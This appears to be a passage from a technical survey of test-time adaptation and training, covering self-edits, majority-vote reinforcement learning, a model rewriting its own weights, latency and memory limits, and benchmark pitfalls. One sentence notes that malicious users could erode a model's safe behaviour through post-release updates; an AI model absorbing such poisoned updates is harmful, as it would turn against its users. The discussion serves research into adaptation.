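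Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, add fast weights to already released models, which avoids training a new one from scratch. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, this raised the scores of four open models by 2.9 to 4.1 points at lengths of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) trains fast-weight models with questions about facts that appeared many updates earlier. This improved overall recall in three designs, though according to the paper, the result needs further controlled replication.

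These methods mainly reduce the computation needed to process long texts. The main test used books from the same collection as the training books, so the results don't show how well the methods handle distribution shift, even though the weights change during use.

### Self-generated training data

Simply training a model on a document is a surprisingly poor way to make it remember the contents permanently. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on short passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, then asked it about each passage without showing it the text. Accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%.

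Their method, SEAL, has the model write its own study material. The model reads the passage and lists what follows from it, and a program trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list together. The researchers call the list a self-edit. Before release, they also train the model to write better ones:

1. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. A program trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit.
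3. Each copy answers questions about its passage from memory.
4. The original model trains on the self-edits that produced the best scores.

After two rounds of this, the model's own study material produced better results than material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last column shows the results when the model learned 200 passages in one training run.

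| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before step 4 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edits, after step 4 | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL fills a gap in the model's knowledge by moving information from passages into its weights, where it takes up no space in later prompts. The base model could already understand these passages when they were in its context. Unlike fast weights, these updates are meant to last. But when Zweiger and colleagues taught the model one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell.

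The method also needs reference answers in step 3. It is slow, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. At that rate, testing the 500 self-edits of two rounds one after another would take four to six hours.

A second experiment let a 1-billion-parameter model choose the transformations and training settings for ARC puzzles. The model succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts (20%) before it was trained to choose them and 29 of 40 (72.5%) afterwards. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment with passages provides, because the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the right settings were known to solve.

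### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, is the usual way to train models to reason. The reward normally depends on a known correct answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces this answer with a majority vote. The model produces 64 solutions to a question, and a program finds the most common final answer. Solutions that end in this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Gradient steps on 32 of the solutions then update the model. The majority answer is a pseudo-label, as in the methods for image classifiers.

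The table gives the average percentage of single answers that were correct before and after this training. The first three tests contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | After | Qwen3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 26.9 | 46.7 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 89.3 |
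| GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | 48.1 | 53.0 |

The models trained on the test questions, without the correct answers, before answering them. For each test, training started from the original model and produced a separate set of weights, which the operator can keep.

Majority voting also works with a fixed model, so the fair comparison is with the original model's majority answers. Zuo and colleagues report that the trained model's single answers eventually became more accurate than those majority answers. This is possible because the program takes a new majority vote at each step, and the votes improve along with the model.

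Most of the gain seems to come from extra computation. On AIME 2024, the model made 80 passes over 30 problems and wrote 64 solutions for each problem per pass, or about 154,000 solutions in total. Models like Qwen2.5-Math are built for competition mathematics, and training on one of the tests also raised scores on the others, which suggests that the training generally sharpened skills the model already had.

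The method depends on the most common answer being right. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions to a problem end in the correct answer and 25% in the same wrong answer. In a sample of 64, the wrong answer will outnumber the correct one more than a quarter of the time, and training will then reinforce it. Drawing more solutions reduces this risk. But if the percentages were reversed, drawing more solutions would make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen as the label. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex problems the most common answer may reflect such a systematic error.

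Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate sampling error from systematic error and conclude that systematic error generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, the same problem as in the two worlds with identical inputs. Their method therefore addresses only sampling error, by making smaller updates when the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers.

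A checker that can verify solutions avoids the problem entirely. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used reinforcement learning at test time. Tandon and colleagues write that it generates easier problems related to the one it has to solve and trains on those first. TTT-Discover applies a similar combination of search and training on the individual problem to open scientific problems.

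This much work makes sense for an Olympiad problem but not for a question about opening hours. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) argues that a system that receives varied requests has to decide for each one whether to train at all, which method to use and whether an existing adapter is good enough.

### A model that edits its own weights

SEAL's self-edits consist only of training data and settings, but a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the model or the software around it, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes. For example, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues let Qwen3.5 models write code to change their own weights directly, with gradients and optimisers blocked.

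In each session, the model receives its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It can run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, either to compare its answers with and without an edit to its weights or to read its own activations. When the conversation exceeds 90,000 tokens, the software starts a new one with the task, the model's notes and a log of its tests, so the model relies on these records to continue its work.

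The 27-billion-parameter model found that many of its answers ran out of tokens, often because it repeated a sentence without stopping. In one early session, it averaged its activations over 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the direction u from one average to the other. It then weakened this direction by 5% in two matrices of one layer:

W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

This raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The researchers then added a safeguard. The software tests each edit on 256 practice problems that the session cannot use, and the model then decides whether to submit it.

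In the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew five times. In three of those sessions it found no edit worth keeping, and in the other two the check showed almost no benefit. The three submitted edits raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the 0.5-point gain could be chance. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% by adding 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. The gains did not accumulate, because every session began with the original weights.

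The check predicted the size of a gain poorly. It showed a 2.5-point improvement for both the edit that actually gained 0.5 points and the one that gained 6.6.

The practice and test problems come from the same pool, so there is no distribution shift. The best edit corrects a fault in the model. It reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%, which probably accounts for most of the improvement. The edit stays in the weights and adds no computation to later answers, but finding it required practice problems with known solutions.

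The smaller models failed to improve themselves by editing their own weights. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and most of its code did not run. The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights, found that the edited version solved nothing, and withdrew. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that this ability emerges with scale, but each smaller model had only one full session on its own weights, without the added check. Under those conditions, the largest model withdrew once and gained 1.1 points once, so the difference is real but rests on few runs.

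A further experiment changed the model instead of the data. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, which reduced the copy's accuracy on 200 problems from 58.5% to zero. The intact model, told only that some values in the copy were corrupted, found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values. It also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, and the copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

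### What changes in commercial products

Developers freeze the weights of frontier models at release, according to an article in Transformer, although widely used chatbots can appear to learn from their users. Telling a model that it did well in a chat does not change its weights. The article gives two reasons for caution about updating models after release. Malicious users could teach a model to be racist, one of several ways that updates can erode safe behaviour, and even well-meaning users could make it forget its original training.

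Customers can sometimes train their own adapters. Google's Vertex AI platform offers this for Gemini, but the adapted model is also fixed until someone trains a new adapter.

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described language models as normally being trained once, frozen and deployed. Neither they nor a news article can rule out exceptions, but an outsider would find it hard to spot one, because a chatbot that recalls a user's job may have a note in a database, and one that suddenly writes better code may be a new release.

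A company could also collect its users' reactions, train on them and release a new version several times a day. The product would adapt quickly to its users, but this would still be periodic retraining, because everyone would use the same fixed weights between releases. The company could also test each version before anyone used it, which isn't possible when a model updates itself during a conversation.

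## When is adapting better than keeping the model fixed?

Tests of adaptive models usually supply each new batch of data only after the model has finished predicting and updating on the previous one. A real camera keeps recording during that time. In use, adaptation therefore has to improve accuracy enough to justify the delay, as well as the extra memory and energy and the difficulty of maintaining a model that keeps changing.

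### Three kinds of time limit

In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested nine adaptation methods under time limits. In the main tests, a ResNet-50 classified ImageNet-C photographs at severity 5 in batches of 64 and was reset for each corruption. On their graphics card, the fixed model needed about 39 milliseconds per batch. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics took 41 milliseconds, Tent 97 and SAR 195. Almost all the extra time comes after the prediction. With Tent, the model returns its answers after 41 milliseconds, then spends another 56 on the gradient step and can't take a new batch until that step is finished.

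One setting has hard deadlines. Batches arrive at fixed intervals, as from a surveillance camera, and while the model is busy the system keeps only the latest one. Batches that it discards score zero. If α is the share of batches served and a_served is the accuracy on those batches, the overall score is

U = α · a_served

A fixed model serves every batch and scores its ordinary accuracy, a₀. Adaptation is therefore better only if

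a_served > a₀/α

If the adapting model handles only half the batches, it must be more than twice as accurate as the fixed model to make more correct predictions overall. Where the fixed model is 18% accurate, the adapting model must be more than 36% accurate. On brightened photographs, the fixed model is already 59% accurate, so the adapting model would need an accuracy above 118%, which is impossible.

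The table shows the strictest case, in which a new batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds. All figures are percentages. CMF is a recent method that takes gradient steps and continually pulls the weights back towards the source model.

| Method | Batches served | Accuracy on those batches | Accuracy needed to match the fixed model | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 100 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
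| Re-estimated statistics | 97.2 | 31.7 | 18.7 | 30.8 |
| ETA | 41.0 | 45.6 | 44.3 | 18.7 |
| Tent | 41.2 | 40.3 | 44.0 | 16.6 |
| CMF | 25.1 | 46.0 | 72.3 | 11.5 |
| SAR | 20.6 | 37.6 | 88.1 | 7.8 |

With twice as long between batches, ETA scores highest, at 39.2%. With four times as long, CMF can keep up and scores 48.9%, the highest of all.

In another setting, late answers lose value gradually. A user submits each batch as soon as the previous answers arrive, so no batch is lost, but the user has to wait while the model finishes its last update. The score multiplies accuracy by

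κ = 1 / (1 + d/(T − λ))

Here λ is the fixed model's response time of 39.9 milliseconds, d is the extra wait, and T is the total wait at which an answer is worth half as much. ETA adds about 58 milliseconds. For an impatient user with T = 50 milliseconds, κ is about 0.15, which reduces ETA's accuracy of 48.4% to a score of 7.2%, below the fixed model's 18.2%. With T = 1,000 milliseconds, κ is 0.94 and ETA's score is 45.6%. The curve comes from psychology research on how people discount delayed rewards, and a different curve would give different scores.

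The remaining setting limits the total time spent on adaptation, as a drone's battery might. Once the model has used up this budget, it stops adapting and keeps its current weights. Processing one corruption normally takes about 31 seconds. With one extra second for adaptation, five of the six gradient-based methods fell to 0.1% accuracy after the model froze, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. This was mostly due to how the methods were implemented. They discard the source model's stored means and spreads, and a few batches had not supplied good replacements. A version of ETA that kept the stored values scored 66.5% on brightened images instead of 1.6%. With a budget of eight seconds, ordinary ETA reached 46.9% across all corruptions.

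Sreeram and colleagues tested 15 corruptions under each of 16 time limits, for a total of 240 tests. CMF was the most accurate method on ten of the corruptions without time limits, but another method did better in 211 of the timed tests. ETA, which had not been the most accurate on any corruption without time limits, was the most accurate in 103 timed tests. CMF did worse than the fixed model in 79 timed tests, about a third. Re-estimated statistics did worse than the fixed model in only 17, and NEO, which subtracts a running average from the features just before the final layer, in none. These counts depend on which time limits the researchers chose, so they are not the odds for a typical application.

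### Skipped images and spare models

An earlier protocol is more favourable to adaptation. In *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, Alfarra and colleagues also supply data at a constant speed, but a second copy of the model makes predictions for any batch that arrives while the first is adapting. For most methods, this copy uses the latest adapted weights. A slow method therefore still makes predictions for every batch but updates on fewer of them. Tent, for example, updates on about one batch in three.

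Under this protocol, SAR's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 43.8% to 36.6%, and EATA's from 48.0% to 44.4%. Both were still at least twice as accurate as the fixed model, which scored 18.0%. SHOT, a method from 2020, scored 40.9% and overtook SAR, which dates from 2023. The gain disappeared only for very slow methods. DDA, which cleans each image with an image-generating model, fell from 35.6% to 18.0% because the unadapted copy handled nearly all the images.

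Sreeram and colleagues object that the protocol ignores the resources the second copy uses, which is unrealistic on a small device. They also criticise how it counts time. If batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, a method that takes 101 milliseconds misses as many as one that takes 200, because it has to wait for the next batch after finishing. In their own version of the protocol, a method that re-estimates statistics processed 50.1% of batches under this rule and 97.2% when the system could hold one batch in memory. The stream's speed also depends on the speed of the fixed model, so the protocol cannot represent an outside limit such as a camera's frame rate.

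These are fair criticisms, but the spare copy is a sensible design where there is room for it. SAR doubles the fixed model's accuracy with the spare copy, but scores less than half as much as the fixed model without it under the strictest deadline. An operator with a server can therefore use methods that would be useless on a single busy processor.

### Memory, energy and repair

Gradient-based methods may need more memory than a small device has, regardless of their speed. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) reports tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, with 7.3 gigabytes of memory. With a batch of 64, methods that only run the network forward needed at most 1.75 gigabytes, while none of the four gradient-based methods fitted. Tent ran out of memory, and a second attempt with a batch of 32 crashed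 the board. The largest batch that worked was 16, which is a problem because *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* found that many methods need large batches to be effective.

*BoTTA* (2025) reports the same pattern on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer, and a Jetson Orin. Computing gradients took much of the memory, and SAR put the heaviest load on the processor. Updates can also take longer relative to predictions on slower hardware. Sreeram and colleagues tested a smaller network on CIFAR-10-C and found that Tent's update took about as long as a prediction on a graphics card but 2.7 times as long on a Raspberry Pi 5. The fixed network was 61.3% accurate. Re-estimating its statistics raised accuracy to 77.2%, and Tent raised it to 79.7%. On the Raspberry Pi, Tent therefore took nearly four times the computing time to gain 2.5 points over re-estimated statistics.

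These comparisons measure time and memory, so energy use can only be estimated from them. If the processor draws constant power, Tent on the ResNet-50 uses about 2.5 times as much energy per image as the fixed model. The processor may draw more power during gradient steps than during predictions, so the true ratio could be higher.

Fixed models are also easier to check and repair. To reproduce a fixed model's mistake, an engineer needs the input and the version number. With Tent, the engineer also needs the weights from that moment and the rest of the batch, because the other images affect the normalisation. Tent changes less than 1% of a ResNet-50's 25 million parameters, so a snapshot of the changed weights takes under a megabyte. But if a thousand cameras each run a model adapted to their own street, engineers have a thousand different models to repair, and a correction that works on one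 may fail on another. Restoring the source model everywhere leaves engineers with one model to repair, but it discards any useful adaptation. Switching adaptation off is not a safe alternative, because a frozen model's accuracy can be as low as 0.1%.

### Stronger models leave less to gain

Most of the large gains from adaptation are for ResNet-50, a 2015 network, on severely damaged images. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of several fixed models and of the best adaptation method for each, without time limits. The results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, are from Sreeram and colleagues. The CLIP results are from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares more than 20 methods. ImageNet-R contains drawings, paintings and other renditions, and ImageNet-V2 contains newer ordinary photographs.

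| Model | Test images | Fixed | Best adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 49.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C | 55.5 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 46.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-R | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-V2 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| CLIP | ImageNet-C | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| CLIP | Four sets of natural images | 57.2 | 63.0 |

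Even these figures flatter adaptation, because choosing the best method for each row requires labels.

A more basic objection is that an operator could use the computing time to run a better fixed model. On the same graphics card, a fixed ViT-B/16 takes 98.5 milliseconds per batch and is 55.5% accurate on ImageNet-C, while a ResNet-50 adapting with ETA takes 97.7 milliseconds and is 48.4% accurate. On ImageNet-V2, where adaptation adds nothing, the ViT-B/16 gains 12 points. But the ViT-B/16 needs its full computing time before it can answer each batch, whereas the adapting ResNet-50 can answer first and update afterwards. If a new batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, the ViT-B/16 could serve only about 40% of them and would score roughly 22%, less than the ResNet-50 with re-estimated statistics.

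For the transformer, SPA was the most accurate method on ImageNet-C, but it took 5.6 times the fixed model's nominal processing time. NEO added almost no time and raised accuracy from 55.5% to 59.2%. It ranked first in 81 of 225 timed tests, though never in tests without time limits.

With CLIP, much of the gain from adapting comes from classifying several altered copies of each picture, which doesn't require learning. A method called TPT makes these copies, keeps the ones that CLIP classifies confidently, and adjusts the text prompt to make the average prediction more confident. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of gradient steps from one to 20, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, and the running time from 26 minutes to 6.7 hours. Making more copies, with a single step, added 3.8 points. Another method, ZERO, leaves every parameter fixed and takes a majority vote over the predictions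 for the confident copies. It averaged 60.9% on the four natural sets, compared with 59.9% for TPT. On corrupted images, though, ZERO scored 23.0%, below unadapted CLIP.

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) repeated such comparisons with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but stronger. On ten sets of specialised images, such as flowers, aircraft and textures, SigLIP alone averaged 73.9% accuracy. Only one of seven adaptation methods improved on this, by 0.2 points. On ImageNet and four variants, the best method raised SigLIP's average from 69.0% to 73.5%, so adaptation was still useful for some shifts. The methods added little to CLIP models already tuned with labelled images.

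Accuracy gains often came with misleading confidence scores. Sheng and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For an older CLIP model on the specialised images, the most accurate method, ECALP, raised accuracy from 55.8% to 59.4% but increased the gap from 5.7 to 32.2 points. A user who relies on confidence scores to decide which cases need a human check might be better off with the fixed model.

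Some large models still benefit from adaptation. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that, with a larger CLIP model, beat all the methods it was compared with on every ImageNet-C corruption, averaging 50.4%. With a smaller CLIP model and improved text prompts, it averaged 38.1%, so the choice of model matters a lot here too.

Whether adapting helps can depend more on the type of data than on the age of the model. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) compares 11 adaptation methods against an unadapted model on five datasets. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, the best method raised the score from 62.3% to 83.0%. On newer ordinary photographs, no method added more than 0.4 points. On online comments, one method raised the score from 55.4% to 71.8%, while another, SHOT, lowered it to 13.9%. SHOT had been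 among the best methods on the tissue slides, so a method's success on one kind of data is poor evidence that it will work on another.

### Retraining on a schedule

How long a model can stay fixed between scheduled retrainings depends on how quickly its accuracy falls as the data change, and adaptation benchmarks provide little evidence about this. ImageNet-C applies its corruptions all at once, and ImageNet-V2 measures a single change to new photographs, so neither shows how much accuracy a model loses per month. An operator can measure that loss by keeping labelled samples from successive months and testing the same frozen model on each month's sample.

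With such a figure, it is possible to calculate a schedule. Suppose retraining costs C, and every day after it the daily cost of errors rises by g. If the operator retrains every T days, the average daily cost is

C/T + gT/2

The average daily cost of retraining and staleness is lowest when the model is retrained every T = √(2C/g) days, where C is the cost of retraining once and g is the amount by which the daily cost of errors grows each day. In an invented example, retraining costs $200 and the daily cost of errors grows by $4 each day. The best interval is then ten days, and retraining and staleness together cost $40 a day. If the data change four times as fast, the best interval is five days and the combined cost doubles to $80 a day. Adaptation is worth using if its computing and remaining errors cost less than retraining at the best interval.

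Late labels can matter more than the cost of training. If correct answers arrive 14 days late, each new model is two weeks out of date on its first day. In the example, this delay adds $56 a day, bringing the total to $96 a day, and retraining more often can't remove the added cost. Test-time adaptation has the clearest advantage in this case because it responds to today's inputs, although it can still miss concept shift.

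Retraining can also be much faster than it first appears. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) reports that training an ImageNet classifier from scratch takes about 342 hours, compared with 9 to 54 minutes to adapt it to 15 corruptions. But starting from a ready-made self-supervised model, preparing the classifier took only 2 minutes with a few labelled examples and 36 minutes with the full set. For teams with such a model and fresh labels, computing time is hardly a reason to avoid retraining.

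### Long context or new weights?

For language models, people disagree about whether the weights need to change after release at all. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out both positions in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* and argues for updating the weights.

Some people expect better training and longer contexts to make updates unnecessary. Models learn far less from each example than people do, but developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of conversations. If training on millions of varied tasks produces a model that learns quickly within a conversation, that model can learn a new job by reading about it. An employee may need six months to become productive, so the model would need to fit six months of experience in its context, but context windows have grown quickly.

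Six months of work is about 1,000 hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, that is nine million words, or roughly 12 million tokens, which is six times a two-million-token context window. That gap looks possible to close, particularly as much of what an employee hears could be left out. But even if the text fits, the model may not use it well. Patel cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that performance can degrade when a model handles longer contexts than it saw in training.

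Patel mainly argues that some skills can't be practised before release. A program can give a thousand copies of a model the same coding task and reward whatever works, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times, and the result may take years to arrive. The information needed to learn such work appears only during use, and a model with fixed weights loses it when the conversation ends. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes into serving users, and none of it improves the model. Storing every user's experience as context would take ever more memory. Storing it in the weights requires compression, which may also help the model generalise.

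Experiments so far support parts of both positions. In tests by Akyürek and colleagues, training on solved examples worked better on average than only reading them, but a model by Tandon and colleagues that compressed a long text into its weights was poor at exact recall. Compression therefore seems better suited to skills than to exact records, which a company can keep in a searchable store. Adapting is also difficult in practice. Updating a very large model during use usually means training small adapters, and according to Maharana and colleagues, researchers still have to work out how to keep the adapters from drifting and how to combine those from different settings.

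Patel's argument shows that experience from use is valuable, but not that a model must update itself while in use. For lessons that many users share, it would be enough to retrain the model centrally and often on users' experience, keeping its weights fixed between releases. This would work less well for one company's unwritten habits, which the company may not want to send to the developer and which would be of little use to anyone else. The realistic options for those are a long context, a store of notes or a private adapter, and the adapter is worth training mainly when the model still can't do the job after reading the notes.

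## Why do benchmark results say so little about performance in use?

Researchers normally test adaptation offline, on a labelled dataset such as ImageNet-C. They feed the images to the model in batches, hide the labels from the adaptation method, and then use the labels to measure accuracy. This allows fair comparisons in principle, because every method can receive the same images. But the researchers can see the labels when they choose a method's settings, and they also choose the source model, the order of the images and when to stop. Any of these choices can change the result by more than the usual difference between two methods.

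### Settings chosen with the answers

In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted between one and six adjustable settings in each of 11 published methods. The methods' developers had often explained little about how they chose these settings. Zhao and colleagues therefore built TTAB, a benchmark that runs the methods under common conditions.

One experiment varied the learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Poor choices lowered accuracy by up to 59.2 percentage points for Tent and 64.4 for SHOT, which learns partly from confident pseudo-labels. The gains from good choices were much smaller. With a small learning rate, taking more steps per batch raised SHOT's accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, but taking still more lowered it to 68.4%.

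A researcher who can see the labels will avoid the settings that fail badly and publish the good ones, but an operator without labels has to guess which settings to use. A wrong guess can reduce performance by many times as much as a right one improves it.

### Each update changes all the later ones

Settings are harder to choose for an adapting model than for a fixed one because each update starts from weights changed by every earlier batch. An update that suits one batch can therefore harm performance on all later batches.

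Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this by using the true labels to choose which version of the model to keep during adaptation. SHOT took up to 50 gradient steps on each batch, and they started the next batch from whichever version had been most accurate on that batch. Accuracy rose over the first few batches but then fell quickly, whatever the learning rate. Tent and NOTE had the same problem.

An invented example shows how the best choice for each batch can be a bad choice overall. After one step, a model gets 45 of the 64 images in a batch right and is 70% accurate on new images. After 20 steps, it has fitted the batch more closely and gets 47 right, but it is only 60% accurate on new images. The program picks 20 steps, so the model gets two more images right in this batch but about six fewer in every later one.

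EATA's penalty and CoTTA's random restoration reduced the problem, but the results varied widely with the learning rate and the number of steps. TTAB therefore uses two procedures for its main comparisons. One resets the model after each batch and uses the labels to pick the number of steps. The other carries changes forward and uses the labels to pick one combination of settings for the whole stream. Both estimate the best a method could do, so an operator should expect worse results.

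### Choosing settings without labels

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested whether settings could be chosen without labels. They ran seven methods on five datasets, trying eight combinations of learning rate and momentum for most methods and eight more for EATA and SAR. They then used various rules to pick one combination for each method, such as taking the settings that kept the model most accurate on source data or those that had worked best on another dataset. Other rules included taking the settings that gave the lowest entropy, or those under which the model's predictions changed least when the images were distorted.

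The table gives the resulting accuracy on ImageNet-C, in per cent. The fixed model scored 18.0%. AdaContrast learns from pseudo-labels and from comparing distorted copies of images. MEMO makes the model's average prediction over several distorted copies of an image more confident, then resets the model.

| How the settings were chosen | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
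| 100 test labels | 30.3 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy on source data | 28.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Another dataset | 31.1 | 14.6 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| Stable predictions | 29.8 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
| Lowest entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.3 | 22.6 |

No rule for choosing settings without labels worked for every method. Choosing by entropy failed badly for Tent and EATA, which already minimise entropy, because a collapsed model is also confident. The ranking of the methods also depended on how the settings were chosen. EATA beat Tent by 4.6 points with settings chosen using the test labels, but lost by 16.5 points with settings from another dataset. MEMO's results hardly depended on the rule, probably because it resets after every image, but it is about ten times slower than the other methods.

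With a hundred labels, accuracy usually came within a point of the best possible, though EATA fell 3.7 points short. A sample this small measures an accuracy near 30% only to within about 5 points, but that is enough to rule out a collapsed model, which is most of what an operator needs it for.

Cygert and colleagues also point out that choosing settings with the test labels can favour methods that have more settings to try. Suppose two methods have the same average accuracy, and the accuracy of each varies between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of eight settings will be about 4.3 points above the average, and the best of 16 about 5.3 points above it, so the method with 16 settings will look about a point better than the one with eight.

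Settings that work on a short stream can also fail on a longer one. With settings chosen on ImageNet-C, Tent was 59.6% accurate on one pass through CIFAR-100-C, compared with 53.6% for the fixed model. Over ten passes, the same settings gave only 28.7%, while the best settings gave 60.4%.

### The source model affects the gain

Zhao and colleagues saved copies of a network at successive stages of its original training and adapted each one. Copies that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate after it, and one adaptation method, SHOT, sometimes made the weakest copies worse. Networks trained on strongly distorted images gained less from adaptation because they already handled many corruptions, but they were still the most accurate once fully trained.

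A large gain from adaptation may only mean that the source model was weak. On the medium setting of Continually Changing Corruptions, Press and colleagues used RDumb to adapt a standard ResNet-50 and raised its accuracy by 21.6 percentage points. A ResNet-50 trained in advance on strong distortions gained only 13.0 points, from 38.9% to 51.9%, but before adaptation it was already as accurate as the standard network was afterwards. A paper that reported only gains would therefore make the worse network look better.

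The benefit of adaptation also depends on the network's final layer. Zhao and colleagues gave a well-trained network a final layer trained on an uneven mix of classes. When the corrupted test images had the same mix, the adaptation method SHOT reduced the error from 12.6% to 5.4%. With a different mix, the error was 96.5% before adaptation and 95.0% after.

### Shifts that no method handles

Most papers test the kinds of shift that suit their method. Zhao and colleagues tested a wider range of shifts, and no method did best on all of them, even when the labels were used to choose its settings. The table gives some of their error rates in per cent. "Clustered" means that images of the same class tend to arrive together. MEMO was reset after each batch, while Tent, SHOT and the rotation task kept their changes from one batch to the next.

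| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, clustered | CIFAR-10.1 | Clean CIFAR-10, severe label shift | ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 44.3 | 44.3 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 85.6 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 27.5 | 79.9 | 19.0 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| Tent | 21.7 | 79.6 | 17.9 | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| SHOT | 21.0 | 51.2 | 14.8 | 39.1 | 89.7 |
| Rotation task | 20.0 | 29.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 67.1 |
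| MEMO | 38.1 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 0.1 | 84.9 |

Every method helps on the usual test, which uses shuffled, corrupted images. But only MEMO beats the fixed model on the newer photographs of CIFAR-10.1, and re-estimating the normalization statistics increases the error tenfold under severe label shift.

ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits in two classes. A digit's colour predicts its class in the training data, but this relationship changes in the test data. Every method in the table has an error above 50%, which is worse than random guessing. Making the network more confident probably strengthens its reliance on colour.

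### Accuracy that comes from the order

MEMO performs much better on CIFAR-10-C when the images arrive in clusters of the same class than when they arrive shuffled. Zhao and colleagues attribute its success on clustered streams to the fact that it treats each image individually. But their version of MEMO makes one shared update for the whole batch and uses the labels to determine how many steps to take, so it may also benefit from having so many images of one class together.

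Clustering could help even a method that learns nothing about the corruption. Suppose all 64 images in a batch show cats. The network labels 30% of them correctly and spreads its other guesses evenly over the nine other classes, about 8% each. "Cat" is then almost certain to be the most common prediction, in which case a program that gives the whole batch the most common label raises accuracy from 30% to 100%. On a shuffled batch, the same program would be right about one time in ten.

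Clustering can also make a useful method look useless. When Tent was reset after every batch, its error was 26.9% on shuffled images and 79.2% on clustered ones, so accumulated damage cannot explain the difference. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) reports a similar error for Tent, 84.4%, on a clustered stream without resets.

The effect of order is clearest in research where the correct label arrives after each prediction, because a program can then ignore the inputs and repeat the previous label. Žliobaitė (2013) pointed out that this predicts well on Electricity, a dataset of power prices that researchers often use to test methods for changing data. A method that forgets everything except the latest examples can therefore score well on it without detecting any change in the market.

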